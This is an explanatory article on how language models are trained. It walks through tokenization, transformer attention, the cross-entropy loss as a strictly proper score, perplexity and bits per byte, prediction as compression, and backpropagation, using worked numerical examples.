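# Next-token prediction and backpropagation: how the loss function shapes what a language model learns

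## What is a language model, and how is it trained?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which compute these probabilities with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

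A language model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating one exercise trillions of times. The model predicts the next piece of a text, a formula called the loss function scores the prediction against the actual next piece, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each parameter to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. This exercise looks too narrow to produce a system that can translate, write software or prove theorems. Researchers still disagree about how much of the finished system follows from the loss, and how much from the data, the network's design and later training.

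### From text to tokens

A model handles text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer breaks rarer words into pieces. Punctuation marks and spaces are also tokenized. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) gives an approximation of about 0.24 tokens per byte for ordinary prose, so a token covers roughly four characters of English.

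Developers choose the size of a model's vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models, the five larger of which share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest, meant for phones, has 64,256. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the developers trained the smallest model on sequences of 40,000 tokens at a stage where the others got 32,000.

### One sentence through a transformer

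Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, a network design from 2017. We can return to the example "So long and thanks for" and treat each word as one token.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each row has 6,144 numbers, so the table alone accounts for about 1.5 billion parameters. The sentence is now five lists of 6,144 numbers, which pass through 61 layers. The list at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. In their chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it as a stream, where each component takes in the current state, computes something from it and adds the result back. The state at "for" begins as that token's row in the embedding table. By the last layer, it must contain whatever the model will use to predict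 what follows the whole phrase.

That requires moving information between positions, which is the job of attention. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but with "wide" in place of "tired" it would mean the road. No fixed row of numbers for "it" could cover both cases. An attention layer therefore uses its parameters to compute three shorter lists from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares that position's query (q) with the key (k) of each position j:

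score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d, for every j ≤ i

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and d is the length of each list. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose "for" scores 2 against "thanks", 1 against itself and 0 against the other three words. The weights are then about 0.56 for "thanks", 0.21 for "for" and 0.08 for each of the rest, so what the layer adds at "for" comes mostly from "thanks". A layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own parameters, and different comparisons can pick up different relations between words.

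The condition j ≤ i, called the causal mask, limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "thanks" are therefore the same whether the text continues with "for" or "to".

A feed-forward network follows attention and processes each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a different set of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result back to the original length. Nearly all the parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model are in these networks. Most of its layers have 192 alternative versions of the network, called experts, and route each token through only eight of them plus one that every token uses. Processing a token therefore uses about 24 billion of the model's 379 billion parameters.

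At the top of the stack, a last table of parameters turns each final hidden state into one raw score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax makes them into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. (Attention uses the same function for its weights.) For the four candidates above, it could go like this:

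| Next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.70 | 5.47 | 0.44 |
| the | 1.42 | 4.14 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0.15 |
| that | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change the probabilities. Unlike this simplified example, a real model gives some probability to every entry in its vocabulary, because e raised to any power is greater than zero.

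### Text as its own answer key

A language model is trained on predictions with known answers, which ordinary text provides without human labelling. In the phrase "So long and thanks for all", the correct next token after "So" is "long", after "So long" it is "and", and so on up to "all". Six tokens give five predictions, and a passage of 1,000 tokens gives 999. The model can make all of them in a single pass because the causal mask blocks each position from using later tokens, including the one it must predict.

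*Nothing from Something* (2026) describes training a small model, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 1,024 tokens, with every token prediction scored. Each training step used 480 passages, so the model made nearly half a million predictions before each change to its parameters. Over 98,000 steps it made about 48 billion predictions, and the run took about two days on two graphics processors. For large-scale training, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports steps of up to 94.4 million tokens.

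The knowledge a model needs to predict the next token depends entirely on the text. Jurafsky and Martin list a few sentences to complete. "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about literature. In a third example, the text continues "The professor said that" with "he", and a model that sees enough sentences like this may come to associate professors with men. The prediction task has the same form in all three cases and doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from the habits of the people who wrote the text.

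Some developers add another task to next-token prediction. DeepSeek-V4 has an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, and its loss has a weight of 0.3 for most of training. DeepSeek-AI left this module out when pretraining the main network of the successor model (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

Throughout training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it. Even if the model gave "for" a probability of only 1% after "So long and thanks", it makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for". This is called teacher forcing, a term that *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

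### Generating text

To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Starting from "So long and thanks for", the textbook's model would produce "all" in 44% of runs, and the next draw would then be based on "So long and thanks for all". The model answers questions the same way. Given "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer comes next, a good model gives "Charles" a very high probability, then does the same for "Darwin" once "Charles" is in the text.

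Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that debates about next-token prediction often conflate training with generation. During training, the context is always correct and the parameters change. During generation, the parameters stay fixed and the context fills up with the model's own output, including its mistakes. Training also processes all positions of a passage at once, while generation produces one token at a time.

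Producing text one token at a time does not in itself limit what a model can write. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce any distribution over texts. However, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that for some tasks, training does not find such a predictor.

### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT

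The idea of predicting the next symbol in a text is older than the computers that made it useful. In 1913 Andrei Markov counted how vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) treats this as the origin of the n-gram model, which predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. After each wrong guess, the subject was told the correct letter before going on, which is the rule of teacher forcing. In one passage the subject got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Context improved the guesses greatly. The best guess without any context is a space, which is right about 18% of the time, but when the subject could see the preceding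 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases.

Later n-gram models did this by machine, storing counts of word sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) contrasts them with neural language models, which can generalise to sequences that were not in their training data. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built an influential early neural language model. Inkpen's timeline in *Introduction to Transformers* (2025) dates the neural language model to 2003, attention to 2015 and the transformer to 2017. OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018. According to AI Engineer's *transformers and attention*, it was a causal transformer trained to predict text and then reused as a starting point for other tasks, though the reported gains still depended on further training with labelled examples. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-2,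 on 40 gigabytes of text from over 8 million documents, or roughly 10 billion tokens.

### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Current models are still trained in that order. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through fine-tuning on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful outputs.

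*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how long each stage of training took. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine more days. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors to produce an improved version.

The largest K2-Horizon model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, very roughly 1,500 times as much text as GPT-2's collection held. Other recent open models fall on either side of it:

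| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | Ettinger and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | *K2-Horizon* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion in the main network | 45 trillion, including images | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The largest open models are even larger. Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for its K3 model. But size alone is a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash matches the base version of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with about a third of the parameters, and credits the smaller model's design and better data.

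The stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but uses more carefully selected text. *K2-Horizon* used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this, including records of AI agents at work, already formatted as chats. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in their mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. The earlier pretraining data has changed too. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. When a base model from 2026 answers a question like a helpful assistant, it may be continuing the kind of text its developers trained it on. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what next-token prediction on ordinary human writing would produce.

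## What does the loss function measure?

The loss function measures how well each prediction matched the actual text. For nearly all language models, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a text begins "She poured herself a cup of", a model might give "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.2, "water" 0.15 and "soup" 0.05. If the next token is "tea", the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it is "soup", the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

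The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, not on how it divided the rest among other tokens. If the model gave "coffee" a probability of 0.2 and "coffee" comes next, the loss is 1.61 whether the other 0.8 went to "tea" or to "gravel". *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of rewards. Only the token that occurred is rewarded, and the others lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

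### Why the true probabilities score best

A bad model can get lucky on a single token, so training works on the average over many predictions, the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that "tea" really follows this phrase in 50% of texts, "coffee" in 30%, "water" in 15% and "soup" in 5%. The expected loss weights each possible loss by how often it occurs:

| Next token | True frequency | Model's probability | Loss | Frequency × loss |
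|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.5108 | 0.2554 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.6094 | 0.4828 |
| water | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.8971 | 0.2846 |
| soup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.9957 | 0.1498 |
| Total | | | | 1.1726 |

A model that gave exactly the true frequencies would still have an expected loss of 1.1421. That figure is the entropy of the text at this point: how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the frequencies. The other 0.0305 comes from the model's errors, and its name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the true frequencies and q for the model's probabilities:

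−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy depends only on the text, so training can reduce only the second term. The proof that this term is never negative takes one fact about logarithms: ln x is at most x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p for each token gives

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The KL divergence is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is at least zero, and is zero only if q equals p for every token. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at the true distribution.

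Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. With such a score, a forecaster does best on average only by reporting the true distribution (*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, 2025). Some reasonable-looking scores aren't strictly proper, such as one that rewards the model with the probability it gave to the actual token. In the tea example, the true frequencies would earn 0.365 on average, while putting everything on "tea" would earn 0.5, so training would produce a model that overstates the probability of the most likely token. Accuracy isn't strictly proper either, because it depends only on which option has the highest probability (Schaeffer and Koyejo, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, 2026).

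The Brier score, which uses squared probabilities, is also strictly proper, but *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives a practical reason to prefer the logarithmic score for text. For a whole sequence, the logarithmic score requires only the probability of the sequence that occurred, whereas the Brier score requires the probabilities of all possible outputs, which are far too many to compute.

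But nobody knows the true frequencies for real text. Most long passages occur only once, so a model with enough parameters could push its training loss towards zero by memorising what came next in each. Developers therefore also measure held-out loss, on text they kept out of training. The lowest achievable held-out loss is also unknown, because no one has measured the entropy of English exactly, and a model's loss only sets an upper limit on it. Shannon took the results of his guessing game as a sign that the entropy per character levels off once a reader can see about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) used language models instead of human guessers and found that in many texts the loss continues to fall up to at least 10,000 characters of context, which means that text from much earlier can still help predict what comes next.

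### From tokens to whole documents

The loss is computed one token at a time, and its sum over a text is the negative log of the probability the model gives the whole text. Suppose a model reads "So" and gives "long" a probability of 0.02. It then gives "and" 0.1, "thanks" 0.25, "for" 0.9 and "all" 0.44, each time given the correct preceding words. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the five numbers, 0.000198, or about 1 in 5,050. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the five losses, 3.91, 2.30, 1.39, 0.11 and 0.82, add up to −ln 0.000198, or 8.53.

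Reducing the token losses is therefore the same as making the document more probable. The argument about the minimum also applies to whole documents, so a model has the lowest possible expected loss only if it gives every document its true probability. The formula does not favour short-range patterns over long-range ones, although short-range patterns may be easier to learn.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

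The average loss in this example is 1.71 nats per token. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity, which here is 5.5. The model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so K2-Horizon, with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, would begin with a perplexity of about 250,000 and a loss of about 12.4. Perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent.

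Average loss and perplexity both depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model splits "thanks" into "th" and "anks" and gives each piece a probability of 0.5. The product is still 0.25, so this model gives the sentence the same probability as the first, and the total loss is the same. But that total is now averaged over six tokens instead of five, which gives a lower average loss of 1.42 and a lower perplexity of 4.1, even though the second model predicts the sentence no better than the first.

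The usual remedy is to divide by the bytes of the text, which don't depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token in nats / ln 2)

The continuation after "So" has 24 bytes, counting the spaces, so both models score 0.51 bits per byte. Plain uncompressed text uses 8.

Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute the claim, made in many papers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer. They scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability, and changed only the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary raises the loss on each token but covers the text in fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 scored best. The scores differ because tokenizers learn from text too. A typical tokenizer makes common strings into single tokens, so even uniform guessing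 over its vocabulary gives ordinary English a higher probability than gibberish. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no strictly proper measure can both score identical predictions equally and score all untrained models equally. Bits per byte accurately measures how well a tokenizer and a model together predict a text, but a difference in it isn't always due to the model.

### Prediction as compression

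Bits per byte is also almost exactly the average number of bits a model would need to store each byte of a text in compressed form. Arithmetic coding does this by turning the text into one number between 0 and 1. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes it as repeatedly narrowing an interval. In the tea example, the encoder gives "tea" the range from 0 to 0.6, "coffee" 0.6 to 0.8, "water" 0.8 to 0.95 and "soup" the rest. If the text continues with "coffee", the encoder keeps 0.6 to 0.8 and divides that range in proportion to the model's probabilities for the following token. At the end of the text, the width of the remaining interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the text, and the encoder stores a number inside that interval. A decoder with the same model makes the same predictions, so it can recover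 the text by checking which range the number falls into at each step.

Identifying a number in a narrower interval takes more digits. For an interval of width w, it takes about −log₂ w bits, which is the total loss in bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the entire text. The five tokens after "So" would take at most about 14 bits, compared with 192 bits uncompressed. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that ordinary language-model training is already training for maximum compression. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text.

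Real models compress text well. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models were released, so the models could not have memorised them. The standard program gzip compressed the articles to 3.03 bits per byte. A Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters compressed them to 0.80, and one with 14 billion to 0.60. The larger model compressed *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, to 1.87 bits per byte.

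These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient also needs to decompress the text. If that size isn't counted, a model could "compress" any text to nothing by storing a copy. Counting the smallest model's parameters at one byte each raised its score on the one-megabyte news sample from 0.80 to about 4,800 bits per byte. Greene estimates that this model would beat zstd, another standard compressor, only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes.

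The parameters don't have to be sent if the encoder and decoder start from the same initial model and train it identically as they work through the file. Only the compressed text is then sent, and its size is the sum of the losses over the whole training run, including those from the poor predictions at the start. *tufazip* (He, 2026) used a version of this method with a 163-million-parameter transformer and a small pretrained starting point. It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, including the decoder, or about 0.84 bits per byte. This was the second-best result on a benchmark that has been running for over 20 years.

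The equivalence is less complete in the other direction. Mazor and colleagues show how to turn a good compressor into an equally good next-token predictor, as long as the compressor preserves alphabetical order, meaning that texts that sort earlier get codes that sort earlier. Arithmetic coding does this, but many compressors don't. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. For example, suppose a file contains a million digits from a pseudo-random generator, followed by the short seed that produced them. A compressor can keep the seed and discard the rest. A predictor that reads from left to right reaches the digits before the seed, so it can only guess them. Next-token prediction is therefore a kind of compression in which the order of the text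 matters.

### The target is text, whether or not it is true

The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the distribution of text. If 70% of the passages that raise a question in a certain way go on to repeat a myth, the best possible prediction gives the myth a probability of 70%. A different answer may be most likely when the same question follows the opening of a medical textbook. But whether an answer is true affects the loss only by affecting what people, or other programs, wrote.

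In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models assign higher probability to correct answers even when the training text doesn't favor them. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the generator could have produced. A model that matched the training text would give the correct solution exactly half of the combined probability.

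When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, slightly under half because the false solutions were shorter. In larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share depended on whether the model could learn which error went with which problem. If it could, the share fell from about 55% to 43%.

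The loss on such a corpus is lowest at exactly 50%, so the extra nine points in the first result must come from the way a limited model falls short of that minimum. Two experiments failed to confirm one natural explanation, that random errors are harder to compress than a correct method. The effect also has exceptions, since one false rule of a different design lost out to the correct answer. Krestnikov's models were small and their subject was narrow, but the results suggest that any filtering works much more against unpredictable errors than against consistent ones, such as widespread misconceptions.

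### The cost of ruling something out

The loss grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the actual token approaches zero. It is 3.0 nats at a probability of 0.05, 6.9 at 0.001, and 13.8 at one in a million. Keeping a little probability on unlikely continuations adds almost nothing to the loss when they don't occur, so a model gets a lower average loss by spreading probability across several continuations wherever the text is uncertain.

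Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case of this, in which a model answers two-way questions with the same confidence c every time and is right in a fraction a of them. The average loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

which gives results like these:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
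| 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.692 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |

The third model is right nine times out of ten, but its loss is almost the same as that of coin-flipping. The second model makes twice as many mistakes and has a much lower loss, because its confidence matches its accuracy. For any given accuracy, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals it. This gives some protection against overconfidence, though it doesn't stop models from inventing facts.

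Developers can change how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Wu and colleagues altered the loss so that training concentrated more probability on the actual token. Perplexity was about the same, but the models with more concentrated predictions reasoned better after later reinforcement learning. This goes against the common intuition that a wider spread helps exploration during reinforcement learning.

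### A digit weighs no more than a comma

The cross-entropy loss is an average that weights every token equally, regardless of importance. In "The patient needs 50 mg, twice a day", giving "50" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the total, the same as giving the comma a probability of 0.5. In a long text, a serious error can also barely change the average. If a model predicts 999 tokens almost perfectly and gives the last one a probability of only 1%, its average loss is 0.0046 and its perplexity is 1.005.

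Veličković and colleagues show that such cases are unavoidable for a wide class of transformers. If one of these models can confidently copy arbitrarily long beginnings of one endless string of zeros and ones, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with an average loss close to zero. They tested a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B on strings of zeros with a single one at the end. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final digit correctly fell sharply, while the average loss approached the loss on a string of all zeros.

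Even on a single short answer, much of the loss can have little to do with whether the model chooses correctly. One test question in Schaeffer and Koyejo's paper asks which safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs, and the correct option is "breathing mask". They split the loss on an answer like this into three parts, for giving any of the listed options, choosing the right one, and using its exact wording. A multiple-choice score depends only on the second part. Across 49 trained models with different tokenizers, most of the variation in bits per byte came from the first.

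Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a loss cannot ignore wording and still be strictly proper for the exact text, meaning that the true distribution is its only minimum. If two different texts express the same answer, a strictly proper loss must depend on which of them the model favours. The model therefore learns phrasing and punctuation along with everything else.

Although every token has equal weight, the tokens a model can predict from spelling and punctuation rules add little to the loss once it has learned those rules. Most of the remaining loss comes from tokens it is uncertain about. Wu and colleagues cite findings that in written-out reasoning, a small group of highly uncertain tokens determines the decisions that the rest depends on. But a model can also be uncertain about choices that don't matter. If it splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large" in one sentence and between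 "guilty" and "innocent" in another, both choices add the same amount to the loss.

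## How does backpropagation turn one error into changes to billions of parameters?

The loss is a single number, but it depends on every parameter used in the prediction. Lowering it requires knowing whether to raise or lower each parameter and how much each change would affect the loss. The direct way to measure this effect is to raise one parameter slightly, run the model again and compare the losses. If raising a parameter by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.004, the slope of the loss for that parameter is about −0.4. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per parameter. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves those with the steepest slopes furthest.

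In a model with billions of parameters, testing how each one affects the loss would take billions of trials for every update. Backpropagation computes all the slopes, the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, in one backward pass through the network. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies rates of change along a chain. If y rises by 3 for each unit of x, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of y, then the loss rises by 6 for each unit of x. The algorithm starts at the loss and works back through the network's operations, reusing the slopes it has already computed.

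### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with one input, equal to 1, and two parameters. These are weights, meaning numbers that multiply whatever comes in. The first weight, 0.5, multiplies the input to give a hidden value h. The second weight, 1, multiplies h to give z, the logit for "tea". The only other token, "coffee", always has a logit of 0. Suppose the next token in the text is "tea". The forward pass goes:

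h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

z = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

probability of "tea" = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) = 1.649 / 2.649 = 0.622

loss = −ln 0.622 = 0.474

The backward pass starts at the logit, where the slope is the predicted probability minus 1 (the next subsection derives this), and works towards the input:

| Slope of the loss for | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the logit z | 0.622 − 1 | −0.378 |
| the second weight | slope for z × h = −0.378 × 0.5 | −0.189 |
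| the hidden value h | slope for z × second weight = −0.378 × 1 | −0.378 |
| the first weight | slope for h × input = −0.378 × 1 | −0.378 |

Both weights have negative slopes, so both should go up. With a step size of 0.1, the second weight rises from 1 to 1.019 and the first from 0.5 to 0.538. A new forward pass gives z = 0.548, a probability of 0.634 and a loss of 0.456.

Changing the first weight directly confirms its slope. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 while leaving the other weight alone lowers the loss from 0.4741 to 0.4703, which gives a slope of −0.376. This differs slightly from −0.378 because the slope changes as the weight moves. For the same reason, the gradient is reliable only for small steps. At a step size of 0.1, the predicted fall in loss is 0.018, which matches the actual fall. At a step size of 10, the predicted fall is 1.78, which is impossible because the loss starts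 at 0.474 and cannot go below zero.

Each weight's slope also depends on the other weight. If the second weight had been 0, changing the first would not have affected the prediction, so its slope would have been 0. If both had been 0, neither would ever have changed. This is one reason training starts from random numbers instead of zeros.

### The error at the logits

The same rule holds for a vocabulary of any size. Write z_k for the logit of token k, and t for the token that actually came next. Softmax gives t the probability e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_j), so the loss is

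−z_t + ln Σ e^(z_j)

Raising any logit z_k raises the second term at a rate of e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), which is p_k, the probability of token k. Raising the logit of the actual token also lowers the first term at a rate of 1. Therefore

slope for z_k = p_k − y_k

where the target y_k is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

In the earlier example, the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.2, "water" 0.15 and "soup" 0.05. If "coffee" comes next, the slopes are 0.6, −0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. An update therefore raises the logit for "coffee" and lowers the others, "tea" the most because it had the highest probability. Across many texts, these changes partly cancel. With true frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the average slopes are 0.1 for "tea", −0.1 for "coffee" and zero for the other two. All four are zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies,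 which is the same minimum derived in the previous section.

The more surprising the actual token is, the steeper the slope at its logit, but that slope always lies between −1 and 0, even though the loss has no upper limit. The slope is −0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 and only slightly steeper, at −0.999999, for one with a probability of one in a million. For a token that the model gave a probability of 0.999, the slope is −0.001, so predictable tokens have very little effect on an update.

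### From the logits to the weights

The last table of parameters in a language model, its output layer, has one row of weights for each vocabulary entry. A token's logit is that row multiplied by the final hidden state, entry by entry, and added up. By the chain rule, the slope for a single weight is the error at its logit multiplied by the hidden-state entry that the weight acts on. If the hidden state in the drinks example has just two entries, 2 and −1, the eight slopes are:

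| Row | Error at the logit | Slope for the first weight (error × 2) | Slope for the second weight (error × −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 1.20 | −0.60 |
| coffee | −0.80 | −1.60 | 0.80 |
| water | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| soup | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Such a table, in which every entry of one list multiplies every entry of another, is an outer product. This is how one error can change so many parameters. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the 250,624 logit errors for one token and the 6,144 numbers in the hidden state determine about 1.5 billion slopes.

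Subtracting these slopes adds a small multiple of the hidden state to the "coffee" row and takes smaller multiples away from the other rows. "Coffee" will then get a higher logit whenever the same hidden state, or a similar one, comes up again. Because different contexts can produce similar hidden states, a prediction in one text can improve predictions in others.

The layers below need an error of their own. Wesselink, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, write out the calculation for a whole batch of examples at once. With X for the inputs to a layer, W for its weights and Y for its outputs, and with D before a letter marking the slopes of the loss, the core of it is:

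Y = X Wᵀ (forward pass)

DW = DYᵀ X (slopes for the weights)

DX = DY W (error for the layer below)

The raised T means swapping rows and columns. The second line is the outer product, summed over all the examples in the batch. The third line passes the error back through the same weights used in the forward pass. Backpropagation repeats these steps for each weight matrix in the transformer, using that matrix's inputs and the error passed back to it.

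The model applies non-linear functions between the matrices. At each one, the algorithm multiplies the error by the function's slope at its input value. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it passes the error back unchanged where the input was positive and blocks it where the input was negative. Attention also carries error back to earlier positions, so the loss on one token can change how the model processes the tokens before it.

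Some parameters receive no error from a particular token. In a model with experts, a token has no effect on the weights of experts that didn't process it. In the embedding table, only the rows for tokens in the passage receive error from the layers above. Large batches reduce this unevenness because the program adds up the slopes from every prediction in the batch before it changes any parameter. Most developers then use an optimiser such as Adam or Muon, which turns the totals into parameter changes with a more elaborate rule than multiplying by a fixed step size.

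### Carrying the error through many layers

Backpropagation multiplies the error at each layer, so over many layers the error can vanish or explode. If each of 61 layers shrank it by a fifth, about one-millionth would be left at the bottom. If each enlarged it by a fifth, it would grow to about 68,000 times its original size.

Transformers avoid much of this problem because each component adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. These additions are called residual connections. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives a rule for any calculation that explains their effect on the backward pass. The slope for an intermediate value is the sum of the slopes arriving from every later step that uses it. With a residual connection, the hidden state goes both into the component and directly into the addition, so the error below the component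 is the error above it plus whatever comes back through the component. Even if all 61 components returned almost nothing, the error would still reach the first layer.

The same rule saves a great deal of computation. The effect of an early value on the loss is a sum over every path between them. If each of 61 layers offers two routes, one through the component and one around it, there are 2^61 paths, or more than two billion billion, which is too many to add up one by one. The backward pass adds the incoming errors at each layer and sends only the total to the layer below, so it covers all the paths in 61 steps.

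### What a training step costs

Griewank shows that computing a function and its gradient together never takes more than a small constant times the work of computing the function alone, however many variables there are. For calculations made of additions and multiplications, the constant is 3 if only the multiplications are counted. In 1982 the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe described it as a common misconception that the ratio is about n + 1 for a function of n variables. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

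Wesselink and colleagues' equations give the same number for a neural network. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in 2 operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass adds 4 more because it has two matrix products of the same size, one to compute the weights' slopes and one to compute the error for the layer below. Together, these give the usual estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. The estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between positions, which add noticeably to the computation for long passages. Topchii, Panchenko and Chekalina (2026) note in *Acceleration of Backpropagation in Linear Layers of Transformer Models* that the backward pass often dominates the computation in fine-tuning.

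The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 24 billion parameters for each token, so training on one token takes about 144 billion operations. Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens takes roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Finding the gradient by nudging one parameter at a time would instead take 24 billion extra forward passes for each token. With this method, the computation used for the entire pretraining run would be enough for about 1,900 tokens.

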